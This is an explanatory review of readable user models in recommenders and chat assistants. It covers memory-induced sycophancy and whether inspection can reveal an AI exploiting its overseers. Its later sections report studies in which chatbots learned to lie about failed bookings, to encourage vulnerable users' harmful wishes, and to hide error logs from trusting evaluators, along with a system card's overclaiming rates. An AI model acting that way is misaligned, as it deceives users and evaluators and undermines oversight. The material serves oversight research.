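Researchers wrote a profile of someone who likes romantic comedies, rewrote it to describe a fan of crime thrillers, and had the recommender score 330 items under each version. The predicted ratings rose by 0.07 stars on average, and by about the same amount for romance, action and crime. The share of crime titles in the top 50 went from 28% to 30%. Steering the network's activations directly raised a probe's estimated probability that the profile described a crime fan from 6% to 100%, but the crime titles still moved by no more than 0.2 places on average.

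The recommender had mostly learned to add two numbers, one for the profile and one for the item:

$$\hat{y} = a(\text{profile}) + b(\text{item}).$$

The predicted difference between items $i$ and $j$ is then $b(i) - b(j)$, and the profile cancels out. Editing the profile raises or lowers every prediction without changing the order of the items. With titles alone as input, the particular combination of profile and item accounted for only 4% of the variation in the network's predictions. Adding item descriptions raised this to 16%.

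Mamie and van den Bergh blame the training task. Every example was an item the person had chosen and reviewed, so the network never saw a film paired with someone who would avoid it. It could predict star ratings fairly well just by learning who rates generously and which items people rate highly.

This also changes what the 3% means. In another test, Mamie and van den Bergh took 200 users and, for each one, hid an item the user had liked among 99 the user had never reviewed, then asked each recommender to rank all 100. They recorded the liked item's average position on a scale where 1 is the top and 0.5 is chance.

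| Recommender | Training goal | Average position of the liked item |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted matrix factorisation | Rank items | 0.806 |
| Most popular items | None | 0.697 |
| Matrix factorisation | Predict ratings | 0.547 |
| Text profile, titles only | Predict ratings | 0.542 |
| Text profile, titles and descriptions | Predict ratings | 0.510 |

The text profile had matched the vector partly because neither could predict what a person would choose. Readability doesn't explain the gap between 0.542 and 0.806, since the opaque model trained on ratings did just as badly. Measuring how much performance is lost to readability would require training a text-profile recommender to rank items, which Mamie and van den Bergh suggest doing next.

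Ramos and colleagues had reported that edits work. They added a liking for some feature to 200 users' profiles, and the share of top-ten items with that feature rose for every feature they tried. The two editing tests used different profiles and items, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but the ranking test makes the reproduction's explanation more convincing. An auditor who changed the profile and checked only that the predicted ratings moved would have passed this system.

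Text profiles do better in the wider literature. *SteerEval* (2026) reports that most studies find them about as accurate as existing recommenders and sometimes better, perhaps especially for new users. Given the reproduction, though, any of these results may come from a task that didn't require the system to know the person's tastes.

### Short enough to read, long enough to predict

Radlinski and colleagues included a length limit in their definition because people can't check a profile they won't finish reading. A longer profile can hold more about a person but takes more effort to check.

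Ramos and colleagues found that error fell as they increased the number of features in the Amazon profiles from one to five, but each added feature helped less than the one before. That suggests a short profile can capture most of what this recommender can use. Even so, 200 tokens was long for some readers. Five master's students judged 50 profiles from each collection and found about three-quarters of them concise, a lower score than they gave for fluency, relevance or informativeness.

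Average error can hide the loss of something important. Ramos and colleagues rank a feature $f$ by

$$U(f) = |\bar{r}_f| \times \frac{n_f}{n} \times s_f,$$

where $\bar{r}_f$ is the person's average rating for items with that feature, on a scale from −1 to 1, $n_f/n$ is the share of their reviews that concern it, and $s_f$ is a measure of statistical strength with a maximum of 2.

Suppose a traveller has written 60 hotel reviews. Two are about wheelchair access, both with the top rating, and 15 are about breakfast, with an average rating of 0.4. If both features get the maximum of 2 for statistical strength, access scores $1 \times 2/60 \times 2 \approx 0.07$ and breakfast scores $0.4 \times 15/60 \times 2 = 0.2$. With room for only five features, wheelchair access could easily be left out, although it may decide whether the traveller can use the hotel. The workshop assistant that had no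 row for safety had the same problem. The traveller could add the missing line, but that would help only if the system responded to the edit.

Mamie and van den Bergh also gave the recommender up to five of the user's own reviews instead of a profile. The error fell only from 1.062 to 1.043 in these runs, which had higher errors throughout. The recommender could read only 300 tokens in total, so this result doesn't show what a much longer record would add.

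Training the profile writer to include more predictive information may make the profile a worse description of the user. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the designers rewarded a language model for writing profiles that helped a second model predict which jobs people would like. The first model sometimes added its own list of jobs the user might like, which helped the second model predict correctly but wasn't a fact about the user. The designers added penalties for length and for this kind of content. Readers also can't easily judge how predictive a profile is. *SciNUP* (2025) cites a study of music listeners that found only a weak relationship between how well a profile seemed to represent them and how well it predicted their choices.

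### Translating the vector into words

Another approach is to keep using the vector and describe it in words. *Demystifying Embedding Spaces Using Large Language Models* (Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues, 2023) presents the Embedding Language Model, which was built to do this. An added component, the adapter, converts a vector into the form in which a language model receives words, so a prompt can include a user's vector within ordinary text.

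The researchers used 25 million film ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site, and computed each user's vector from ratings alone. For each training example, they picked five films the user had rated highly and five rated poorly, and asked PaLM 2, a larger language model, to write a ten-point description of a person with those tastes. The Embedding Language Model learned to write the same description from the vector, without seeing any film titles.

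The researchers checked each description by giving it to a separate ranking system and comparing the resulting order of films with the user's ratings. A description that captures what is in the vector should predict those ratings well. The researchers also blended pairs of users' vectors to make imaginary users. The Embedding Language Model described these more consistently than GPT-4 and PaLM 2 did when combining two written profiles. It did better still on vectors the researchers had pushed towards one trait, such as a love of funny films, probably because extreme tastes are easier to predict. Ordinary mixed tastes may be harder to put into words.

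The recommender still uses the vector, so it loses no accuracy, but the overseer can no longer be sure that the system runs on the description she reads. Her corrections to the description have no effect until someone converts them back into numbers. The description may also be partly invented. PaLM 2 wrote each training example from ten films, so the finished model may have learned what PaLM 2 associates with a type of viewer as well as what the vector contains.

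Some newer systems connect text summaries and opaque vectors more closely. *TEARS* (2024) aligns the two. It recommended better than a family of opaque systems and responded to simulated edits, though its designers didn't test it with users. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (2026) rewards a profile writer both for text that helps predict the user's next choice and for text whose vector lies close to those of the items the user chose. If such methods prove reliable, they could recover much of the lost accuracy, but their designers would still need to check that correcting the text changes the ranking.

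### When the system has little data

Robotics offers evidence that a readable model can be more accurate than an unreadable one. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compared ways for a self-driving car to predict a human driver. In the simulation, two trucks block the middle and right lanes ahead. The car does best if it merges into the left lane in front of the human, who will slow down to make room.

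In one version, the car uses an explicit model of the driver, which assumes that the driver is trying to maximise $\theta^{\top}\phi$. Here $\phi$ lists features such as distance from other cars, forward progress and smooth steering, and $\theta$ gives the weight of each. The car has to learn only the weights. A person could read them, although the researchers didn't test that. In the second version, a neural network predicts the driver's movements from past movements, without assuming that the driver has goals.

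When the theory was correct, the car that used it needed about a tenth as much data. The neural network caught up only when the researchers gave it examples of ideal merges. When it learned from the car's own trips, it didn't improve. Its initial predictions didn't account for drivers reacting to the car, so the car always waited, and the data from its trips never included a driver making room.

The researchers then simulated drivers who did not fit the theory: drivers with blind spots, drivers who planned only one step ahead, and aggressive drivers who tried to stay in front. The explicit theory still did better at first with every kind of driver, and the neural network caught up in most cases but never overtook it. Some of this was luck. The theory wrongly predicted that aggressive drivers would slow down, so the car merged early, which happened to work well. Swamy and colleagues expect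 that a black-box predictor would usually do better in the end, given enough of the right data.

An AI that works with one developer or evaluator probably has little data about that person, which favours an explicit model. But results from a simulated driver are weak evidence about real people, and the outcome depended heavily on the task. In an earlier version of the task, the car approached from behind to make the driver move over, and most of the wrong predictions still led to the right plan.

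### Profiles that make an assistant agree too much

A recommender that reads a person's profile only has to predict her, but an assistant also has to tell her when she's wrong, and reading a profile can make it less likely to do so. Researchers call the tendency to agree with or flatter users too readily sycophancy.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then asked five language models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't say or suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The models answered with no background, with a student's actual conversations, or with a memory profile condensed from those conversations.

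| Model | Sycophantic answers with no background | Change with conversations (percentage points) | Change with a memory profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three of the models, the short readable profile did much more harm than the long conversations it came from. But only the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user.

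A later experiment helps separate the two explanations. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief. They then asked models a related question, along with either the whole conversation or the notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from it. They counted how often a model switched to the user's mistake after answering correctly without any background. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time with the conversation and 41.2% with notes from Mem0, the worst of three memory systems. On science questions, the rates were 1.1% and 3.5%.

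They also varied the content and the prompt independently. These are the results for the moral questions:

| Text supplied | Minimal prompt | Prompt presenting the text as memories |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| Extracted notes | 27.7% | 31.2% |

Presenting a conversation as memories increased sycophancy, which gives some support to Jain and colleagues' suspicion. Replacing the conversation with notes increased it more. The notes tended to keep what the user had said and leave out the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the sycophancy rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% if the user had admitted the mistake.

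This can largely be fixed. When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's notes with summaries of similar length that kept both sides of the conversation, sycophancy on the moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and accuracy on a separate memory test rose slightly. Bensal and colleagues warn that the summaries would probably get worse over a long history, because they had no way to reconcile new information with old.

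Withholding notes is a cruder remedy. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models and report a median failure rate of 97% on sycophancy caused by stored memories. That figure overstates the everyday risk, because they searched for cases that would trigger the problem and counted a case as a failure if any one of three answers was sycophantic. Their test of a filter that passed on only memories closely related to the question is more informative. Sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%.

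*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that in such cases the assistant is relying on an old belief when the task calls for facts or newer information, rather than giving in to something the user has just said. If a memory file notes that a developer considers a safety test sound, an assistant asked to review the test may be less likely to find fault with it. She could read the note and delete it, provided she realised it was affecting the review. None of these experiments involved developers or evaluators, but their memory files would work the same way.

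A translated vector avoids this problem because the system can show the description to the overseer without showing it to the assistant. But then the description she reads has no effect on the answers, and she has to trust the translation.

### Which models are cheap to write down

Making the model explicit should reduce accuracy only slightly when the outcome depends on a few facts that are easy to state, such as a dietary restriction, or when the system has too little data for an opaque model to learn much more. The loss is likely to be larger when the system has thousands of observations of someone and has to predict choices that she couldn't explain herself, or when a rare need decides the outcome. How much larger is still unclear, because the reproduction's ranking test used a text profile trained for a different task.

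The beliefs that matter most for oversight are mostly easy to write down. The AI's estimates of the overseer's priorities and error rate, and its confidence in an action, take up a few lines, so the limit on length hardly affects them. Getting accurate figures out of the network is harder. The list grows if the overseer's reliability varies with the task. An AI that kept separate error rates for 50 kinds of decision would predict her mistakes better than one that kept a single average, but she would have 50 figures to check.

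## Does seeing the model help people catch errors and bias?

Seeing 50 figures helps an overseer only if she can spot the wrong ones. Users are well placed to do this because they know their own age, job and plans better than any tool does. Bias is harder for them to catch. If an assistant gives worse answers to people it classifies as poor, a poor user sees an accurate label and a plausible answer, but she can't tell what answer a richer user would have got.

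### TalkTuner's user study

Chen and colleagues asked 19 people, most of them highly educated, to try three versions of the TalkTuner interface. One was an ordinary chat window, another added live readings of four user attributes from the probes described earlier, and the last also let participants adjust those readings and see how the answers changed.

After six turns of conversation, the readings were right 78% of the time on average. With four attributes shown, a typical user would see about one wrong reading ($4 \times 0.22 = 0.88$). If the errors were independent, only 37% of users would see four correct readings ($0.78^4$), so most would have at least one error to catch.

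The readings were right less often for women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%). Both figures are below 78%, so they can't be a breakdown of it. They probably include earlier turns, when the chatbot had less information. With only 19 participants, a few unusual people could produce a gap this large. If the gap is real, women would have to make more corrections than men to get the same service.

A wrong reading may be the chatbot's mistake or the probe's, and the user can't tell which from the bar on the screen. If the probe is wrong, the chatbot has no error to correct.

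Nearly half the participants found biased responses. In one case, the chatbot cut a trip to the Maldives from ten days to eight. A user who saw only the eight-day plan would have no reason to connect its length with her profile. To find the bias, she needs a second answer for comparison, which she can get by using the control buttons. She may be able to catch a mistake about herself just by reading the chatbot's model of her, but to catch bias she usually has to change that model, at least briefly.

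Even then, one comparison is weak evidence, as with the novice-to-expert test. Developers can run thousands of comparisons, so they could also find biases too small for anyone to notice in a single conversation.

Ten participants trusted the chatbot more when it had modelled them correctly, and less when they found biased answers. Losing trust over biased answers makes sense, but gaining trust because the model is correct is risky. In the earlier example of the flights to Hawaii, a user who really was poor would have seen that the chatbot had modelled her correctly, and she might have trusted it more while it hid the direct flights from her.

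Some participants also felt uncomfortable about the readings or worried about their privacy. Chen and colleagues conclude that the dashboard can change people's attitudes and their understanding of how a chatbot works, but they didn't measure whether it led anyone to a better decision. Researchers could test this fairly simply by secretly setting everyone's socioeconomic status to "low" in the chatbot's model, asking participants to find the fastest way to Hawaii, showing the dashboard to only half of them, and counting how many in each half found a direct flight. Without such a test, TalkTuner is evidence that people can find problems when given a dashboard to explore, but they may not look at it when they are just trying to book a holiday.

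### How much there is to catch

TalkTuner covers only four broad attributes, while assistants often make much more specific claims about their users. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) tested 12 language models by giving them three facts about each of 150 invented people and asking for personalised writing, such as a dating profile, a letter of recommendation or a description of the person's apartment. Another language model judged 143,616 claims in the results and counted a claim as over-inference if it rested on a stereotype or on nothing at all. It classed between 35% and 49% of each model's claims as over-inference. On a sample of 400 claims, it agreed with a human annotator 95% of the time about which were over-inferences.

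These rates don't measure how much of a real profile is false. A claim counted as over-inference even if it happened to match the invented person's full biography, and some tasks, such as describing a stranger's apartment, required making things up. The rate was 59% for the most imaginative tasks and 27% for the most concrete ones, such as choosing a gift. By contrast, Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT's saved notes were mostly grounded in what users had said.

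An overseer could ask the assistant to mark its own guesses, but Qwen3-8B, a small open model, marked only 13.0% of its claims as over-inference, while the judge marked 48.7%. Across the 12 models, those that reported the least over-inference tended to do the most of it (correlation −0.60). With so few models, this result is uncertain, and the confidence interval runs from −0.90 to slightly above zero.

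The self-audit was more useful within a single model. Given a random pair of one supported and one unsupported claim, the models ranked the unsupported one as more doubtful 58% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So an overseer with 50 entries to check could reasonably have the assistant put the most doubtful ones first. But how few guesses an assistant reports is not a good basis for choosing it over another.

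People find mistakes when they read a list of inferences about themselves. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built software that draws inferences from a person's exported ChatGPT history and links each one to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users rated 215 inferences about themselves. They judged 77.2% accurate, were neutral about 7.0%, and thought the remaining 34 or so were wrong.

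One participant had pasted in a job advertisement, and the software recorded a detail from it as a fact about the participant. Another found someone else's name recorded as their own. A third complained that the software had recorded a single request as a lasting habit. All three could tell how the mistake had happened, which would help a developer fix it, for instance by treating pasted text separately. The links to the original messages probably helped them, although the study had no comparison group without links. TalkTuner did not show which messages its readings came from.

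Discomfort was a poor guide to which inferences were wrong. Participants felt uncomfortable about 22 inaccurate inferences, but also about 15 accurate ones. Someone who looked only for inferences that bothered them would flag some accurate ones and miss the errors they didn't mind. The researchers' software made the inferences, so participants weren't finding mistakes in any assumptions ChatGPT itself had made about them.

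### The assumption that a user wants reassurance

When a user asks "am I in the wrong?", an assistant has to work out who she is and what kind of answer she wants. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, propose that many flattering answers arise because the model mistakes a request for an honest opinion for a request for comfort. The user can't tell whether a warm reply reflects a judgement that she behaved well or an assumption that she needs cheering up. If she could see the assumption, she would know how much weight to give the reply.

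Verbalized Assumptions is a prompting method in which the model, before replying, must list its three most likely "mental models" of the user, each with a description and a probability. One message came from someone who felt left out because a friend hadn't invited her to a wedding. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, gave a probability of 0.5 to a user who was hurt and seeking validation, 0.3 to one who was confused and wanted an explanation, and 0.2 to one who was angry and wanted empathy.

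Another version of the prompt calls for scores from 0 to 1 on nine fixed dimensions. Five come from psychologists' work on the kinds of support people seek: emotional support, companionship, belonging, information and practical help. The other four are whether the user wants validation, wants objectivity, is right, and has more information about the situation than the model.

The researchers tried the open-ended prompt on three collections of personal questions. "Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' descriptions, appearing in 12% to 16% of them. One collection consisted of Reddit posts in which people who had behaved badly asked whether they had. On these posts, the phrase appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's descriptions and 27% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. For ordinary chatbot conversations, the most common phrases were mostly about creative writing.

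These descriptions partly match other people's judgments. Annotators scored 90 messages on the same nine dimensions, and the largest models' scores separated high from low cases about 72% of the time, where chance is 50%. But the annotators hadn't written the messages, so their scores were also guesses.

Asking a model for its assumptions can also change its behaviour. Replies were sometimes more sycophantic after the scoring prompt than without it. In simulated 20-turn conversations, the models increasingly assumed that the user wanted emotional support and companionship, and the increase was steeper when the earlier assumptions stayed in the conversation history. A display should therefore ask for the assumptions in a separate copy of the conversation and keep the answer out of the original.

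Cheng and colleagues used steering to test whether the assumptions influence the replies. They trained probes to predict the nine scores from the activations of two Llama models, then shifted the activations along each probe's direction at nine strengths, from strongly against the assumption to strongly towards it. Another language model rated the replies from 1 to 5 on how much they validated the user's feelings, how indirect they were, and how much they accepted the user's framing of the problem.

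Pushing towards assumptions such as "wants emotional support" or "is right" made the replies more validating. The rank correlation between the strength of the push and the rating was above 0.89 for all but three of the probes. Pushing towards "wants information" or "wants practical help" made them less validating, with correlations below −0.79 for every probe. A stronger push almost always had a stronger effect, but the correlations don't measure the size of that effect. For the user's framing, the change was consistent but small.

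The researchers also steered against sycophancy directly, which reduced it by a similar amount but lowered a general score of answer quality by more than 50% in the worst case, compared with about 10% for steering the assumptions. This supports the idea that sycophancy comes partly from what the model assumes about the user, but doesn't prove it. Cheng and colleagues note that the probes may have learned features of the wording that only correlate with the assumptions. Many of the probes' labels also came from a different model. Llama 3.1 8B's own stated assumptions made worse labels than those of the larger Llama, which is another reason to be careful about trusting a small model's account of itself.

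Pushing a model towards the assumption that the user wants objectivity made its replies more indirect, with correlations above 0.89 for all but one probe. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that a model steered away from objectivity becomes more opinionated and therefore more direct. A user who saw "wants objectivity: 0.3" on a display and raised it to 1, hoping for a straight answer, might get more hedging even if she had read the assumption correctly.

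Cheng and colleagues think models assume that people want comfort because models learn from conversations between people, who expect different things from one another than from a machine. To test this, they showed crowdworkers the same questions in two settings, one in which the asker was addressing a person and one in which the asker was addressing an AI. For questions phrased to seek reassurance, such as whether an outfit looks all right, crowdworkers judged that the asker wanted validation or emotional support in 94% of responses in the human setting and 58% in the AI setting. For the Reddit posts, the figures were 68% and 54%.

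But the two groups answered different questions. Workers in the human setting judged what the asker was seeking, while those in the AI setting imagined asking the question themselves and said what they would expect. People may want comfort from a machine without expecting to get it. In a separate task with more closely matched wording, people also associated messages to an AI more with information and practical help, so the gap is probably real, though perhaps smaller than 94 against 58.

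Even in the AI setting, people expected comfort in more than half the responses. A developer would therefore let some users down whether it trained the assumption away for everyone or left it in place. This is a good argument for showing the assumption to each user, since she knows which kind of answer she wants. Cheng and colleagues suggest a dashboard for this as future work, so there is no evidence yet on whether people would use it well.

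Developers and evaluators rarely ask an assistant for comfort, so its assumptions that the user is right or better informed matter more to them, for example when an engineer asks for a review of her own safety test. The evidence is weaker for these cases. Steering had small and inconsistent effects on factual questions and on medical questions that contained a false belief. If a model lacks the knowledge to correct a user, assuming that the user might be wrong won't supply it.

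### Displays of the assistant's own traits

Viégas and Wattenberg's original proposal included a display of the chatbot's model of itself alongside its model of the user. Two experiments from the MIT Media Lab tested displays of the chatbot's own traits, such as empathy and sycophancy, with nothing about the user. They still provide evidence on whether ordinary people can use readings taken from a network's activations, because they had far more participants than TalkTuner's study and compared people who saw a display with people who didn't.

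In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional support chatbot. They all predicted how strongly the chatbot would show various traits. Then 42 of them saw a circular chart of trait scores, which the software had calculated from the activations at the end of their instructions. The others saw only definitions of the traits.

Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. They expected the chatbot to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and factual, and less sycophantic, than its scores indicated. Participants made these predictions before seeing the chart, so the errors suggest that people need help but not that the chart provides it. Calling the predictions errors also assumes that the software's scores are correct. The researchers tested the scores on instructions written to produce each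 trait at five levels. The level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for traits such as empathy, but only 34% for hallucination, so participants' predictions about how factual the chatbot would be may have been more accurate than the chart's scores.

The chart didn't change what people built. Participants who saw it wrote an average of 1.64 versions of their instructions, against 1.58 for the others, and the finished chatbots had similar traits. The chart also didn't make people more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. Karny and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too easy, since most sensible instructions produce an acceptable support chatbot. But at least one participant, who had asked for truth and honesty, saw from the chart that the chatbot gave these little priority, and then received false information from it.

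People liked the chart anyway, rating its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7. By the end, they also trusted their chatbot more than the group without the chart did (5.60 against 5.13). Trust hadn't risen significantly more during the session for people with the chart, so some of this gap may have been there from the start. If the chart did cause it, people gained confidence in chatbots that were no better than the other group's, and a developer who wanted to appear open could gain users' trust with a display that doesn't help them.

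The second experiment had better results. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, had 246 people talk to two chatbots for ten minutes each, one a standard assistant and the other willing to play any character. Participants rated six traits before and after each conversation. The researchers measured the error as

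$$\text{error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{t=1}^{6}(r_t - s_t)^2},$$

where $r_t$ is the person's rating of trait $t$ and $s_t$ is the software's score, both on a scale from −1 to 1.

In the first conversation, nobody had a chart, and talking to the chatbot made people's ratings less accurate. The average error rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for the standard assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-playing one. In the second conversation, 81 people again had no chart, 85 had a chart that never changed, and 80 had a chart that updated after every message and highlighted the largest change.

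Participants with either chart made smaller errors than those without, by 0.36 standard deviations, and the live chart beat the fixed one by 0.32. These effects are modest. With a difference of 0.36, a random person with a chart would do better than a random person without one about 60% of the time. Only the group without a chart became more confident in its ability to predict the chatbot, and its accuracy didn't justify that confidence. For an overseer, avoiding this overconfidence may matter more than the gain in accuracy, since someone who knows she can't predict a system is more likely to check it.

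The study's main weakness is that the chart showed the same scores the researchers used to grade participants' answers. Karny and colleagues reply that participants had to judge the whole conversation, which meant combining many readings. That is a fair point, but people who had watched the readings had still already seen most of the answers.

One participant, P224, asked the chatbot for advice on making friends and starting a career in audiobooks. P224 looked at the live chart but decided to judge by the replies, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the maximum empathy rating of 1. The software's average empathy score was −0.38. That 1.38-point difference would produce an error of 0.56 even if P224 had matched the other five scores exactly.

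By the study's measure, P224 was one of the least accurate participants. But the replies read as supportive, and the software takes its score just before the chatbot starts writing. The researchers had shown that the scores change when the chatbot is told to be more or less empathetic and when it receives messages meant to provoke a trait, but not that a low score before a kind reply predicts anything that would matter to the person reading it. Another participant, P146, had the fixed chart, which showed the chatbot as very slightly empathetic, and disagreed with it because the replies seemed robotic and uncaring. The software's later scores agreed with P146.

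P224 had no independent way to decide between the chart and the replies. Errors in a display of the user model would often be easier to catch, because people know their own age and occupation. The MIT results are therefore fairly good evidence that people can follow a live display and become less overconfident, but only indirect evidence about whether they would catch mistakes in a user model. The participants may have been more like a developer who reads a chatbot's assumptions about strangers. She doesn't know the users, so she needs to test whether the readings predict how the chatbot treats them.

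## Can inspection show that an AI is exploiting its overseer's weaknesses?

A developer who reads a chatbot's assumptions about strangers would want to know whether it treats some people worse because they are unlikely to object. As in the deferral example, an AI could also exploit the overseer herself. If it knows which mistakes she misses, it could hide bad actions among them.

An AI can learn to exploit its overseer's weaknesses without anyone intending it. Developers train assistants on people's ratings, and training makes whatever earns high ratings more common. If a reply scores well because the rater can't check it or is easily flattered, training reinforces it just as it would a correct reply. If raters differ in what they fail to check, an assistant that can tell them apart will earn higher ratings than one that treats them all alike.

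### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to behave safely. They trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the chatbot talked to these users, and training then made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely.

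In one task, the chatbot tried to make a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a bad rating when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, it often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. None of the users could see the error, so the chatbot could learn to lie without knowing anything about the individual user.

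In the therapy-style conversations, by contrast, the researchers gave only some users a weakness. Their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they approved when it encouraged a harmful wish, such as using drugs. The other users seemed independent and didn't reward such encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, so any cue that separated the two groups was probably enough.

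Standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks didn't detect the problem. The chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same on them as it had before training. Reading transcripts at random wouldn't help much either. An auditor who read 100 conversations would find two with vulnerable users on average, and 13% of the time ($0.98^{100}$) she would find none.

She could use a reading of the chatbot's user model to decide which conversations to check. Suppose a probe for "easily persuaded" correctly classifies 95% of vulnerable users and 95% of the others. Among 10,000 users, it would flag 190 of the 200 vulnerable ones and 490 of the others. Most flags would be wrong, but 28% of the flagged conversations would involve a vulnerable user, compared with 2% of all conversations.

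The reading wouldn't prove that the chatbot was exploiting anyone. A chatbot that models a user as dependent on it might respond with extra care, which is why Garrabrant doubted that anyone could tell helpful thoughts about people from manipulative ones. To establish exploitation, the auditor has to compare how the chatbot treats two users who differ only in the weakness. Williams and colleagues did this by giving the same user different character traits, which is the novice-to-expert test with gullibility in place of expertise. Someone who already suspects a particular weakness can run this test without reading the user model, so the reading is most useful for finding out which weakness to test.

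The chatbot's account of its motives was little help. When the researchers let a version trained with 10% vulnerable users reason in writing before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being and rarely stated a harmful motive. When they confronted it about tailoring its replies, it either ended the conversation or admitted and defended the tailoring.

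This study's main weakness is that all its users were simulated. Williams and colleagues point to a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on ratings led language models to mislead human evaluators about factual and programming questions. The stakes in that study were lower, and the evaluators had been hired to judge the answers. Since then, Cheng and colleagues' steering experiments have linked flattery in ordinary chatbots to the assumption that a user wants emotional support. The experiments don't show that those chatbots seek out vulnerable people.

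Milder versions of the booking lie also appear in current products. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's technical report on the model, describes a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra took on 54,218 programming tasks from the company's own staff. An automated monitor flagged low-severity misbehaviour, a category that includes overstating confidence and claiming too much success, in 13.62% of the tasks, compared with 19.46% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't show whether either model overclaimed more to people who were less likely to check.

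### What the evaluator can't see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when an evaluator sees only part of what the AI does. Suppose the AI produces a sequence of events $s$ with true value $G(s)$, but the evaluator sees only $O(s)$, such as a log file. She forms a belief $B$ about what happened and rates the AI accordingly. Training then rewards the AI for

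$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(s))}\left[G(s')\right],$$

which is the average value of what she thinks may have happened.

In one of their examples, an AI installs software and can hide any error messages. The numbers here are invented for illustration. The installation succeeds half the time, and success is worth 10. A failure the evaluator knows about is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −8 because nobody fixes it. Skipping the installation is worth 0.

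If the log contains no message about the software, the AI either skipped the installation or hid a failure. The evaluator assigns probability $p$ to a hidden failure, so she rates such a log at $-8p$. An AI that hides errors gets an average rating of $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (-8p) = 5 - 4p$.

| What the AI does | True value | Rating from a trusting evaluator ($p = 0.2$) | Rating from a suspicious evaluator ($p = 0.8$) |
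|---|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Installs and hides errors | 1 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1.6 | −6.4 |

Showing errors is always the best action, but the trusting evaluator rates hiding them higher. Hiding errors benefits the AI whenever she rates a silent log above an admitted failure, which happens here when $p < 0.5$. Lang and colleagues calculated a similar threshold for their own version of the example, and in their experiments the AI switched actions exactly where they predicted.

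Now suppose the AI works equally often for both evaluators. If it always hides errors, its average rating is $(4.2 + 1.8)/2 = 3$, the same as if it always shows them. If it can tell the evaluators apart, it can hide errors from the trusting one and show them to the suspicious one. This raises its average rating to 3.6, but the true value of its work falls from 3 to 2. So in this case the AI gains from hiding errors only if it has a model of its overseer.

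If the trusting evaluator could read that model, she might find an entry such as "assumes a silent log means a skipped installation" and know which part of the work to check. But finding no such entry wouldn't rule out that the AI was hiding errors. If every evaluator were as trusting as she is, training could produce an AI that hid errors out of habit, without any belief about who was reading the log.

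Suspicion has its own cost. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, a successful installation leaves no message by default, and an evaluator who is too sceptical reads the silence as a sign that the AI skipped the job. The AI then learns to produce long logs that she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next steps. They prove that if training on partial views leads to the wrong behaviour, the AI must do at least one of two things: make the evaluator overrate it more than the best behaviour would, or sacrifice real value to stop her underrating it. (The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to her.)

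An accurate model of the evaluator can also help fix the problem. Lang and colleagues gave the training process an explicit description of what the evaluator sees and what she concludes from it, so it could correct for her blind spots when inferring what she wanted. In three of four test cases, the AI then chose the truly best action, while standard training got all four wrong. In the remaining case, her ratings weren't enough to identify what she wanted, and the AI kept hiding errors.

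The evaluator should be able to read and correct this description, because she knows better than anyone what she would conclude from a silent log. Small mistakes in it matter little, as long as her ratings contain enough information. Describing her beliefs about thousands of lines of activity would take a lot of work, so Lang and colleagues suggest describing only her expectations about the features that affect her rating.

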